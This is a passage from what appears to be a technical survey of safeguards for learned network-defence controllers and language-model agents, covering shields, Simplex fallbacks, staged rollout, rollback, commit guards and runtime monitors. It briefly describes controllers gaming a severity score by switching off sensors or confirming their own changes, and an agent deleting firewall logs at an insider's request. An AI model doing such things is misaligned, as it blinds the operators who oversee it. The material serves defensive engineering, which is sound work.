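
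5⁵ × 2 × 6 × 4 = 150,000

In four of the six values for the requirements, the defender has already broken a requirement, so 100,000 positions are unsafe at the start. The procedure then adds 19,238, 6,392, 256 and 384 unsafe positions in four rounds, after which nothing changes and 23,730 safe positions remain. The starting position is one of them, so the network is "defensible", which means the defender can meet both requirements forever against any attacker who respects the limit. If the starting position had been in the attractor, that would have proved that no defence exists.

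The researchers give a short example of play, with the attacker moving first:

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker spreads over the VPN link | Workstation compromised |
| Defender inspects the workstation | Workstation detected |
| Attacker spreads to the database | Database compromised |
| Defender isolates the database | Database isolated |
| Attacker destroys the workstation | Workstation destroyed |

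Three machines are still active (the gateway, the web server and the backup), so the defender has broken neither requirement. But the attacker controls the gateway and can destroy one more machine. If the defender merely inspects something, the attacker can destroy the gateway and leave only two machines active. Only two of the defender's 25 combinations of action and target bring back a machine: repairing the workstation and reconnecting the database. The shield must block the other 23, although most break no requirement immediately.

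### Safe networks with few clean machines

Hsain and Almuhammadi then measured how well the defender did within the safe positions. They trained a defender and an attacker against each other, rewarding the defender for clean machines and the attacker for the opposite. The shield kept both of them within the safe positions. They repeated this for four variations of the network, with ten training runs each:

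| Network | Safe positions | Machines clean on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| Many more links | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| Attacker may destroy without limit | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay active | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| VPN link removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

All five networks are defensible. The defender kept 22.7% of machines clean in the network with many more links and 80.7% in the one without the VPN link, although the two differ by only 548 safe positions. The attacker can eventually reach every machine in both, but extra links let a compromise spread faster. The proof covers only whether the defender can always meet the requirements and doesn't measure how much of the network the attacker holds in the meantime.

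The requirements are also weak. A compromised machine counts as active, and the attacker may control the database as long as the backup is unharmed. At 22.7%, only about one machine in five is clean, which few companies would call safe. The example company would also need to require that no attacker ever controls the database, and might then find that no defence meets all the requirements.

The percentages are less certain than the proofs because they depend on how well the attacker learned. With unlimited destruction, the defender kept more than 75% of machines clean early in training, but this fell to 47.5% as the attacker improved. A better attacker might reduce the other figures too.

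### Solver checks inside the learning loop

An earlier system used a solver to check the controller's actions during training. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) simulated an industrial network, such as a power grid, with 100 or 200 devices. Detectors gave each device a risk score, but there wasn't enough energy to run them all. The controller chose how many detectors to run and how high a device's score had to be before it wiped and reinstalled that device.

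Before each action, an SMT solver checked whether any arrangement of detectors could carry it out within the expected energy limit and with enough detectors on every device. If none could, the action did not take effect, and the agent received a penalty and chose again. After each permitted action, a second check tested whether the energy actually used and the losses from wiping healthy devices were within set limits.

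The trained agent removed the attacker from every device in more than 99% of simulated attacks. It also earned more reward with the first check than without it. But that check covers only the proposed action and, unlike a game-based check, doesn't consider what an attacker could force later. The second check finds violations only after they happen, so it can discourage but not prevent them.

### A simple controller in reserve

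The Simplex design keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from a complex one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while they ran. A decision module watches the system and switches to the trusted controller when the complex one brings the system close to danger. The design requires no proof about the complex controller, but the decision module and the trusted controller must be correct.

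The switch has to happen while the trusted controller can still help. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose trusted controller only brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop. At 20 metres a second and a deceleration of 5, that is 40 metres. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the rover can travel another two metres between checks, so the module should switch at 42 metres or more. The same design adds a rule for handing control back to the learned controller afterwards.

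Auto GCAS, an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, works in a similar way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its trusted controller as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

For the example company, the trusted controller could be a short script that loads a rule list an administrator has approved. This works well for requirements that the network moves towards violating gradually. For example, if at least three servers must keep running, and an attacker could stop one before the script reacts, the decision module should switch to the script when four are left. It works less well for Invariant A, because a single edit can open a closed firewall, and loading the approved list doesn't retrieve data that a guest has already copied. The company would have to check each edit before it takes effect.

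The design can also protect against a controller that an attacker has taken over. *S3A* (2012) applies it to industrial equipment whose complex controller may contain malware. The decision module monitors the computer's behaviour as well as the physical machinery. An earlier version put the trusted parts on a separate chip. A company should likewise run its script and decision module where the learned controller can't change them.

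The hardest part is often the switching rule, which engineers must design separately for each system. If the rule switches away from the learned controller too early, the company gains little from using it. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) also warns of sudden changes at the handover and proposes blending the two controllers' outputs instead. Blending works for a steering angle, but not for a firewall rule, which is either applied or not.

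### Steering a trained policy

A controller can blend the probabilities of its actions, though. Mujtaba and colleagues did this with the agent whose reward had left out three important servers. The fixed rule described earlier, which takes over after signs of compromise, is a special case of their method. In general, they combine the trained policy with a second policy that favours protecting chosen servers:

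π(a | o) = (1 − α) · π_trained(a | o) + α · π_protective(a | o)

Here a is an action, o is what the controller observes, and α sets the strength of the steering, from 0 to 1. Operators can change α during an attack without retraining.

These are the results on the 16-machine network when the protective policy favoured confidentiality, which meant guarding the database and the sign-in server:

| Controller | Damage score for the three servers | Original reward |
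|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| Trained policy, α = 0 | 0.61 | −588 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.29 | −991 |
| α = 1 | 0.27 | −3,648 |
| Fixed rule (α switches between 0 and 1) | 0.28 | −970 |

Half-strength steering achieved nearly all of the reduction in damage and reduced reward by about 400 points. Full strength reduced reward by another 2,657 points, leaving it below that of an agent that took no defensive action. Some damage remained in every case, partly because the third server was still exposed.

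Steering makes bad actions less likely but doesn't forbid them. If the trained policy would take a harmful action 90% of the time, the steered policy still takes it at least 45% of the time at α = 0.5. Steering is therefore better suited to priorities, such as which server to protect first, than to rules that must always hold.

### Networks too large to solve

A common objection to shields is that the number of positions grows too fast. The procedure solved the five-machine game almost instantly, and its running time is only proportional to the number of positions and moves. But each extra machine multiplies the positions by five, so with the same requirements, ten machines give about 469 million positions and fifteen give about 1.5 trillion.

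The usual way to keep the model small is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. If the firewall treats 100 guest laptops alike, the game may need to record only whether any of them is compromised, which takes two values instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Alshiekh and colleagues needed only 602 states for the water tank, although a real water level can take infinitely many values. A simplified model must include everything that could happen, but it often also includes impossible events, and the shield then blocks some safe actions.

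Another approach is to divide the problem into smaller ones. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) does this by computing safe regions for parts of a model separately. In a company, this would work best if the parts of the network had few connections between them.

Building the model also takes work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that produces the model and the shield automatically for small grid worlds whose rules already exist as code. A company has its firewall rules as code, but it would still have to model what attackers can do.

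### Compromises nobody has detected

The shield for the five-machine network uses a table that lists permitted actions according to which machines are compromised. A company could use the table to compare network designs, but its controller couldn't look up the right row during an attack because a real defender doesn't know about every compromised machine.

Carr and colleagues' shields avoid this problem by keeping a list of every state that fits the observations so far. They permit an action only if it is safe in all of those states. To build such a shield, designers need to know which events are possible, but not how likely they are. In one test world, an agent has to avoid a robot it can't always see. When the shield once blocked two of the agent's moves, the agent scanned the area instead, which shortened the list of possible states.

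These lists strengthen the first objection, because n states can form up to 2ⁿ different lists. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits the length of the lists by combining smaller shields.

If an attacker can compromise any machine without leaving a trace, the shield's list of possible states soon includes the one in which every machine is compromised, and there may be no safe action in that state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses error rates instead of only listing what is possible. It estimates from labelled data how often a sensor misreads each state, and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. If the true rates fall within the estimated ranges, every permitted action meets a minimum probability of staying safe for a set number of steps. In four case studies,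 this improved safety over earlier methods. A company would have to estimate the rates from past attacks, and a new attacker may be much harder to detect.

### Attackers outside the model

A shield's guarantee covers only the attacker moves that its designers included. The five-machine game assumes that the attacker makes one move per turn, uses only the listed links and tries to destroy at most two machines. A faster attacker, or one who finds another forgotten VPN connection, could break the requirements even if the shield works perfectly.

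Alshiekh and colleagues' shields can fail abruptly if behaviour contradicts the model. When the researchers solve the game, they count any such behaviour as a win for the defender, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. After the first contradiction, the shield is no longer required to block anything. A company therefore needs a way to detect when the model no longer fits, and a safe default to switch to.

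Designers can reduce the risk by assuming a stronger attacker. Hsain and Almuhammadi proved that restricting the attacker can never shrink the set of safe positions, so a defence that works against one attacker also works against another with fewer of the same moves. Their network remained defensible when they removed the limit on destruction, so the limit wasn't needed to prove that a defence exists.

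When a model's probabilities are learned from data, a shield can plan for a range of values for each probability instead of a single estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that assumes the worst values in each range and becomes less restrictive as the model improves. This approach handles limited data well for machines that fail at a steady rate. It is less convincing for attackers, who can change their behavior after the company collects its data.

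### Shields that block too much

Almost any action on a real network has some small chance of contributing to a violation, so a shield that blocks every risky action may leave the controller with nothing useful to do. Carr and colleagues note that a shield designed only to avoid bad states can block every action, so they also require that the agent can reach its goal. On the example network, including Invariant B (customers can reach the web server) in the game would serve a similar purpose.

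Hsain and Almuhammadi measured the share of the defender's actions that their shield permits, averaged over the safe positions that can arise on the defender's turn. The shield permitted 71.8% of actions in the original network and 46.3% when the attacker could destroy without limit. These figures overstate the defender's useful choices because they include actions that change nothing, such as repairing a working machine.

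*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proved that the obvious remedy, tolerating a small probability of harm, has a drawback. Suppose half of all incidents begin on a laptop and half on a server, and the company accepts at most a 50% chance of an outage. Each type of incident has a cautious response, which never causes an outage, and a risky one, which always does. A controller stays within the limit if it takes the risky response only for laptops or only for servers, but taking it for both causes an outage every time.

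When an incident begins on a laptop, the shield can't observe what the controller would have done about a server. Blocking the risky response in both cases interferes with two acceptable controllers, while allowing it in both lets the unacceptable one through. So no shield can guarantee the limit without sometimes interfering with controllers that stay within it.

One solution is to decide in advance where the controller may take its permitted risk, for example only on laptops. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of a controller's past choices. They add the choices one at a time and keep each only if the shield still guarantees that the risk stays within the limit. In their experiments, these shields were far more permissive than other safe shields, but building them can require very large logs. A shield that changes after every step of an incident can let an unsafe controller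 through, even though each version is safe by itself, so a company that uses this method should update its shield only between incidents.

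## Test environments, staged rollout and rollback

Solvers and shields are only as accurate as their models of the network. A company can find some of what a model leaves out by testing a change on a copy of the network, then on a few real machines, while keeping a way to undo the change.

### One change in four stages

Suppose staff machines at the example company can connect to any internet address on any port. The controller proposes to allow only ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports, so that malware on a laptop has fewer ways to send data out. A solver confirms that Invariants A, B and C still hold. It also lists the traffic that the change would block, which is everything on more than 65,000 ports, but it can't determine which of those ports the staff need.

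The company could find out in four stages:

| Stage | What the change does | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | Blocks traffic on a working copy of the network | Scripted office tasks still succeed |
| Report-only mode | Records what it would have blocked on the real network | Someone has explained every logged connection over a full month |
| Small group | Blocks traffic from ten staff machines | A week passes without a new fault |
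| Everyone | Blocks traffic from all staff machines | Administrators confirm the change and keep the old rule list |

In the twin, the mail program stops working because it uses port 993, so the controller adds an exception. But the twin doesn't include the payroll program, which sends a file to the bank on port 22 at the end of each month. Report-only mode reveals this only if it is running at the end of a month. It refuses no connections, so it can't show how programs react to a refusal. Those reactions appear in the small group, where a backup program retries every refused connection immediately and slows the laptops down. Without a small-group stage, a bad change can reach every machine at once, as the faulty CrowdStrike and Cloudflare files did.

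These stages take weeks, and a controller can't wait that long to isolate an infected laptop. For urgent changes, the company has to test the controller itself beforehand, limit how much each action can affect, and be ready to undo it.

### From simulation to a digital twin

Hammar (2026), in *CSLE*, describes an open-source platform for testing controllers this way. Its digital twins run the same software and configuration as the target network, with scripted customers and attackers. A single defensive change in a twin can take several minutes, and a policy needs thousands of attempts to learn, so most of the training happens in a much faster simulator:

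1. Build a twin from a description of the target network.
2. Run attacks in the twin and record the alerts and other measurements.
3. Use these records to estimate how the network behaves, and build a simulator from the estimates.
4. Train a policy in the simulator, where each step takes milliseconds.
5. Test the policy in the twin. If it does badly, collect more data and repeat.

Step 2 needs a lot of data. For a controller that blocks suspicious traffic at a gateway, the supplement, *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026), reports 21,000 samples of 30 seconds each, about a week of running time. Alert counts with and without an intruder still overlapped, so a single sample was often not enough to tell whether an attack was under way.

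Hammar tested policies for four tasks, such as moving servers between network zones and deciding when to rebuild a compromised copy of a service. The policies did slightly worse in the digital twin than in the simulator, and much better than fixed rules. This is encouraging, but the simulator's statistics came from the same twin, so the small gap doesn't show how the policies would perform on a network that differs from the twin. Hammar didn't try them in production, for safety reasons.

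Policies trained in a simulator built without such measurements may transfer less well. Du and Kiekintveld cite a success rate of only 66% for policies moved from CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE contests, to a matching emulated network. The figure comes from the original CybORG report.

### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test on equipment that the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses for security exercises. The network had 37 virtual machines, simulated office workers and an automated attacker. The defender received new alerts every 30 seconds and could either switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers ran 134 attacks of two hours each.

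They trained two reinforcement-learning agents in a simulator, one of them with 1% false alerts and 1% missed attacks. They compared the agents with a fixed rule that acted on every machine with an alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience reading logs. The cost in this table combines the harm from machines the attacker controlled with the disruption from machines the defender cut off, so lower is better. It covers the runs with simulated office workers.

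| Defender | Attacker explores widely | Attacker takes a direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained without noise | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with noise | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The agent trained without noise limited the attacker more than any other automated defender, but it disrupted so much normal work that it had the highest total cost. Only the agent trained with noise beat the fixed rule. Against the direct attacker, who took few valuable machines, doing nothing beat every automated defender. That result depends on the scenario's cost settings, which penalized lost availability heavily.

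The main problem was false alerts from ordinary office work. Adding the simulated workers raised the noise-trained agent's penalty against the direct attacker by about 80%. People were much better at ignoring false alerts, although two or three people per attacker is a very small sample.

Before giving a controller any authority, a company could run it in report-only mode on live alerts for a month and count the healthy machines it would have cut off. This wouldn't show how well the controller handles a real attack, because actions that the controller only records don't affect the network.

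### Training on an emulated network

Du and Kiekintveld trained the defender in FOE-Dreamer on an emulated network of eight machines running real software, without a separate simulator. The defender learns to predict how the network behaves and then practises mostly on imagined attacks, so it needs fewer of the slow attacks on the emulated network. Training used eight copies of the network for three days. Each attack lasted about eight minutes, which left time for at most about 4,100.

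The trained defender's average loss was 48 against a cautious attacker who withdraws from suspected decoys, compared with 102 for the best standard learning method, 138 for a hand-written rule and 178 for doing nothing. Against a bolder attacker, the average losses were 38, 76, 88 and 285, in the same order.

The "operational networks" in the paper's title are emulated, with scripted users and attackers. Training also required a record of what the attacker did at each step, which a company wouldn't have during an intrusion. On a single network, 4,100 attacks would take 24 days of continuous running. The results therefore support training in a digital twin, but don't show that a company could safely train a controller on its live network.

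### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a controller handles 300 attacks in the twin without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each trial, independently, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 chance of passing 300 independent trials, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. Passing all 300 trials therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence.

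As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/n, so the company needs about 300 such trials to claim a rate below 1%. If one trial fails, the company needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim.

A 1% failure rate is high for a controller that makes 200 changes a day, since two of them would be bad. To support a claim of less than one bad change a year, the controller would need to complete about 219,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take more than two years on one twin.

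The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the controller will meet. An attacker looks for situations in which the controller fails, so the failure rate under attack may be much higher. An updated controller needs new trials.

### Phased rollout in a current product

Microsoft's agent for sign-in policies moves a policy from report-only mode to full effect in five phases. According to *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*, the agent can plan such a rollout for any report-only policy that covers all users. It assigns groups of users to phases, starting with small groups that the policy is unlikely to disrupt. It estimates disruption from each group's size, how active its members are, and how often earlier policies blocked them.

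An administrator reviews the plan, can change the groups, and has to approve the plan before the rollout starts. The original policy stays in report-only mode for everyone, while a copy takes effect for the first group. The administrator decides when to move to the next phase or go back. The agent can act alone only to stop the rollout, which it does if the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase.

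That threshold can miss a serious fault that affects few people. Suppose a phase covers 200 people who sign in equally often, and the policy locks out all 15 accountants. This blocks 7.5% of sign-ins, so the rollout continues. It would also continue if the policy locked out only the company's two administrators. A company should therefore check separately that its essential accounts still work.

### Limits on what one action can affect

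*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that tests urgent responses in a "response sandbox", a lightweight digital twin. Before the system isolates a machine, the sandbox checks for knock-on failures, such as the loss of the only DNS server. The system must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes.

One paper describes a system that gathers information freely, carries out reversible actions after an automatic review, and needs a person's approval for anything irreversible or high-stakes, including disconnecting a machine. However, other passages in the paper require a person's approval for every change, so it is unclear how much the system may do alone.

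There is also no evidence yet that the sandbox works, because Vallabhaneni and colleagues didn't test it. They measured how well the system detected attacks and how quickly it made a recommendation (a median of 6.3 seconds, not including the sandbox).

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes language-model agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. Before each repair, the system works out which services and customers a failure would affect, whether other equipment could take over, and whether other work in progress would worsen the effects. If the possible damage exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the repair and calls an engineer. It also limits how often the agents act and how many devices they affect at once.

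The system saves each device's configuration before changing it. It then monitors the device for a set period and restores the old configuration if the device fails its health checks. Agents gain authority to handle a category of fault after a sustained record of success, and lose it automatically if failures rise.

Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults and made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases. Customers noticed none of the unnecessary repairs. These are among the few figures from a production network, but the paper gives only percentages. Without counts, readers can't tell how rare a harmful repair might be. The faults were also mostly ordinary breakdowns, whereas an attacker might trigger repairs deliberately.

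Barriers in the network can also limit damage. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of agents that configure shared routers, found that a better interface made the agents succeed more often but didn't change how often they harmed other customers' settings. The routers already kept customers apart. The study had only 4 to 20 runs per condition, so this is weak evidence.

### When the network changes before the action

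A change can pass every test and still be out of date when it goes live. In the earlier example, the controller and an administrator each deleted one of two overlapping rules, and the two deletions together shut customers out. The simplest safeguard is to cancel an action if anything has changed since the controller last checked, but on a busy network that would cancel many harmless actions.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three such safeguards, which they call commit guards, on 16 database operations, including granting a role, replacing a password and disabling an account. A second program changed the data after the agent had read it but before the agent acted. Some of these changes made the action unsafe, such as withdrawing an approval, and others were harmless, such as updating an audit note.

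| Guard | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Undeclared hazards caught |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks if anything in the system has changed | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Blocks if the record in question has changed | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Blocks if a stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0 of 5 |

All three guards stopped every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. The researchers then added five hazards that no condition covered, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it. The guard that checks conditions missed all five. The other two guards caught the three hazards that altered the record itself but missed the two that altered only a different table.

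For a firewall, a company could use Invariants A to C as the conditions and have a solver check them at the moment of each edit. It could also cancel rare, high-stakes edits if the rule list has changed at all, and accept some delays.

A check may not prevent an unsafe action if something changes between the check and the action. When researchers forced a change into that gap, 45.5% of all actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. With more natural timing, at most 0.2% were unsafe, but an attacker might be able to time a change to fall in that gap.

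A guard shouldn't rely on the model to report which version of the record it read. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the guard let an unsafe action through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across three models, but never when the surrounding software tracked the version.

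The guard's message also affects how often a model retries an unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small models. When the message reported only that the version had changed, and the models could read a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When the message named the failed condition and gave its current value, the rate fell to 1.6%.

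### Snapshots and timed reversal

The simplest way to undo a change is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the settings saved just before the change. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, saved an agent's files before every risky command and restored them if the command failed. All 20 attempts to restore them worked, which by the rule above supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 14%. Copying 250 megabytes of files added 1.8 seconds to a task that normally took 4.7 seconds.

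This system treats a command as failed only if the command reports an error. A firewall command that opens the database to guests reports success, so the system would discard the snapshot. The system needs another test to determine when to roll back.

One option is to reverse every change automatically unless somebody confirms it in time. Juniper's network devices have a command for this, which restores the previous configuration after ten minutes by default. If the controller blocks the whole staff network, as in the earlier example of the wrong prefix length, no administrator can confirm the change, so the device restores the old rules.

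A timer that undoes unconfirmed changes works only if it runs on the firewall and an administrator confirms the change from the staff network. If the controller could confirm its own changes, it would probably confirm one that cut off the staff network, because its own connection would still work. During an attack, the timer also lets the attacker back in if nobody confirms the block before it expires.

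### Undoing whatever makes things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, make the undo depend on a measurement. STRATUS is a group of language-model agents that repair faults in cloud services. It gives each state s of the system a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service guarantees + w₃ · unhealthy machines

The weights w are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the state before the repair, runs the commands, and keeps the result only if

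μ(after) ≤ μ(before).

STRATUS undoes its commands in reverse order if they leave the severity higher than it was before they ran. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, installing a bad version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the installation and the severity returns to 15.

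If every undo works perfectly and only one agent makes changes at a time, the severity after any finished repair is never higher than it was at the start. Chen and colleagues call this transactional no-regression. To make undo reliable, STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two standard sets of cloud faults. Chen and colleagues attribute much of its success on complex faults to its ability to undo a failed repair and try another. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which are now old. The evidence for undoing agents' actions still comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field.

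The guarantee does not cover severity during a repair, which customers may notice. The score also counts only visible trouble, which is a more serious problem for security. Opening the database to guests sets off no alert, so STRATUS would keep that change. Switching off a sensor lowers the number of alerts, so it would look like an improvement. A company could fix the database problem by giving infinite severity to any state that violates Invariant A, B or C, and using a solver to check for violations. It would also have to stop the controller from changing its own sensors.

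### What remains after an undo

Undoing a change can't retrieve data that has already been copied, and neither can the Simplex design's approved rule list. If a mistake leaves the database open for just ten minutes, a guest on a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download up to 7.5 gigabytes. Timed reversal therefore protects Invariants B and C much better than Invariant A.

Some actions need a second action to offset them. Yan points out that restoring files can't unsend a request to another service, so a system that rents a cloud machine and then fails must cancel the rental. If passwords leak, the company has to replace them.

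Restoring only part of a system can create a new problem. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malware from a program, scans it and records that it is clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the agent's record, the agent may release the infected version as safe. On the example network, restoring last week's firewall rules but not the controller's memory could leave the controller relying on a deny rule that no longer exists.

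Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored a random saved point from each run, and checked what no longer matched:

| Problem after restoring | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|
| The saved point left out something the agent needed | 67.2% |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside the system had changed | 11.4% |
| The agent acted differently the second time | 67.7% |
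| An outside action had happened, but the agent had no record of it | 2.3% |

These figures aren't rates of security breaches, because most of the tasks were ordinary computer work and the researchers counted any mismatch that could affect the result. The last figure is low partly because few tasks involved outside services. E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine including its memory, had neither of the first two problems. A company should likewise save the firewall's rules and the controller's memory together.

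Even a complete snapshot can't cover actions outside the system. Wu and colleagues tested an agent on 96 tasks that involved making a payment, sending a message or changing an outside resource, and interrupted each task between the action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, it repeated the action or lost track of it in 90 cases. When it recorded first, it failed in 93 cases, typically because it skipped an action that had never happened. The outside service can help by giving each request a unique number and ignoring repeats.

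## Monitoring the controller in operation

A company can roll back a bad change only after somebody notices it. There are three things to watch: the settings, the controller's behaviour, and the effects on users and attackers. On the example network, each would reveal different failures:

| Failure | Settings | Controller's behaviour | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule opens the database to guests | Revealed at the next check | Revealed only if the edit is unusual | Revealed when a guest connects |
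| A new rule cuts the web server off from the database | Missed, because Invariants A to C still hold | Revealed only if the edit is unusual | Revealed when orders fail |
| The controller blocks and unblocks the same guest laptop every few minutes | Missed, because both rule lists are valid | Revealed | Revealed only if the guest complains |
| A forgotten cable lets guests bypass the firewall | Missed | Missed | Revealed when a guest uses it |

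### Checking the live settings

Continuous checking reads the rules from the running devices and repeatedly tests them against the invariants. It therefore covers cases that a solver checking the controller's proposals misses, such as edits that a technician makes directly on the firewall or a device that fails to load its new rules.

Microsoft does this for the switches in its Azure data centres with RCDC (Reality Checker for Data Centers), described in *Validating datacenters at scale*. RCDC checks forwarding tables, which determine where a switch sends each packet next. Tracing packets through the whole network would require an accurate snapshot of every table, which is hard to take because the tables in a large data centre change constantly, as Zeng and colleagues explained in *Libra* (2014). If a monitor reads one switch's table five seconds before its neighbour's, and a route changes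 in between, the combined tables may show a loop that never existed.

RCDC gives each device a local contract, derived automatically from the network's design. For example, a contract might require a switch to send packets for a certain rack through one of four links. If every device meets its contract, the whole network works correctly. RCDC can therefore check the devices separately and in parallel, without a snapshot of the whole network. It can still miss a fault that comes and goes between two checks.

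The example company has only one firewall, so it has no snapshot problem, but its monitor could lose contact with the firewall. *Switch as a Verifier* (2022) points out that a central checking server is a single point of failure and needs reliable connections to every device. If the monitor's connection passes through the firewall, a bad rule from the controller could cut it off, so the monitor should raise an alarm whenever it can't read the rules.

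Live settings can satisfy every invariant and still differ from what anyone approved, which engineers call drift. A controller that makes 60 changes an hour would make a fixed approved list out of date within a minute, so the monitor should test whether

live rules = last approved rules + recorded changes since then.

Any mismatch means that a device has failed or that somebody made an unrecorded edit. This test doesn't catch gradual drift, such as a hundred recorded changes that each open the database to one more staff machine. A solver can reveal such drift by listing the exact difference between the live rules and the last set that an administrator reviewed.

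The controller's permissions can also drift. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends logging every change to an agent's identity and privileges and auditing the logs regularly.

### Stepping a monitor through a log

Some failures involve a sequence of actions that are each acceptable alone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads confidential data and later sends a message outside the company. Most access-control software judges each request separately, so it can't connect the two. A runtime monitor stores earlier actions and can therefore detect the sequence.

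Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order and timing of events. Suppose the company's rule is "every change that widens access is reviewed within 30 minutes or reversed". For each change c, this becomes

G( widens(c) → F≤₃₀ ( reviewed(c) ∨ reversed(c) ) )

G means "at every moment", and F≤₃₀ means "at some moment within the next 30 minutes". The English sentence gives no deadline for the reversal, but this formula applies the 30-minute limit to both. A change widens access if the solver's exact difference lists any newly allowed traffic.

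The monitor has to store only the changes that are still waiting, with their deadlines:

| Time | Event | Changes waiting | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Change 1 opens the database to a staff machine | 1 (until 10:30) | Not broken so far |
| 10:05 | Change 2 blocks a guest laptop | 1 (until 10:30) | Not broken so far |
| 10:12 | Change 3 opens the management port to guests | 1 (until 10:30), 3 (until 10:42) | Not broken so far |
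| 10:21 | An administrator reviews change 1 | 3 (until 10:42) | Not broken so far |
| 10:42 | The deadline for change 3 passes | 3 (overdue) | Broken |
| 10:50 | An administrator reverses change 3 | None | Broken |

Change 2 never goes on the waiting list because it only narrows access. No log entry marks the violation at 10:42, so the monitor needs its own clock to detect it. The reversal at 10:50 closes the security hole but does not undo the violation.

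Stepping through the log also exposes a weakness in the rule. If an administrator reviews change 3, rejects it and forgets to remove it, the rule still holds. The company should replace "reviewed" with "approved".

A monitor could also act before the deadline by calling a second administrator at 10:35 or reversing the change automatically. Tallam lists six responses besides allowing or refusing an action: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Tallam's software takes less than ten microseconds to make each decision, but nobody has tested the complete design on a live agent benchmark.

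### What a finite log can't settle

The table says "not broken so far" because a log ends before the future does. What a log can prove depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can a log confirm it? | Can a log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| No guest ever connects to the database | No | Yes, with one connection |
| The controller eventually isolates this infected laptop | Yes, once it does | No |
| The controller eventually isolates every infected machine | No | No |
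| Every change that widens access is reviewed or reversed within 30 minutes | No | Yes, when a deadline passes |

No log can confirm or refute the rule that every infected machine is eventually isolated. An infected machine that is still connected could be isolated later, and another machine might become infected tomorrow and stay connected forever.

Adding a deadline, such as ten minutes, makes the rule refutable. If the rule also covers only infections that begin on Monday, a complete log can confirm it by ten past midnight on Tuesday.

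Monitoring depends on a complete and accurate log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. They recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

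### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Rules cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Out-of-distribution detection flags situations unlike those the controller was trained on, because its decisions are less trustworthy there.

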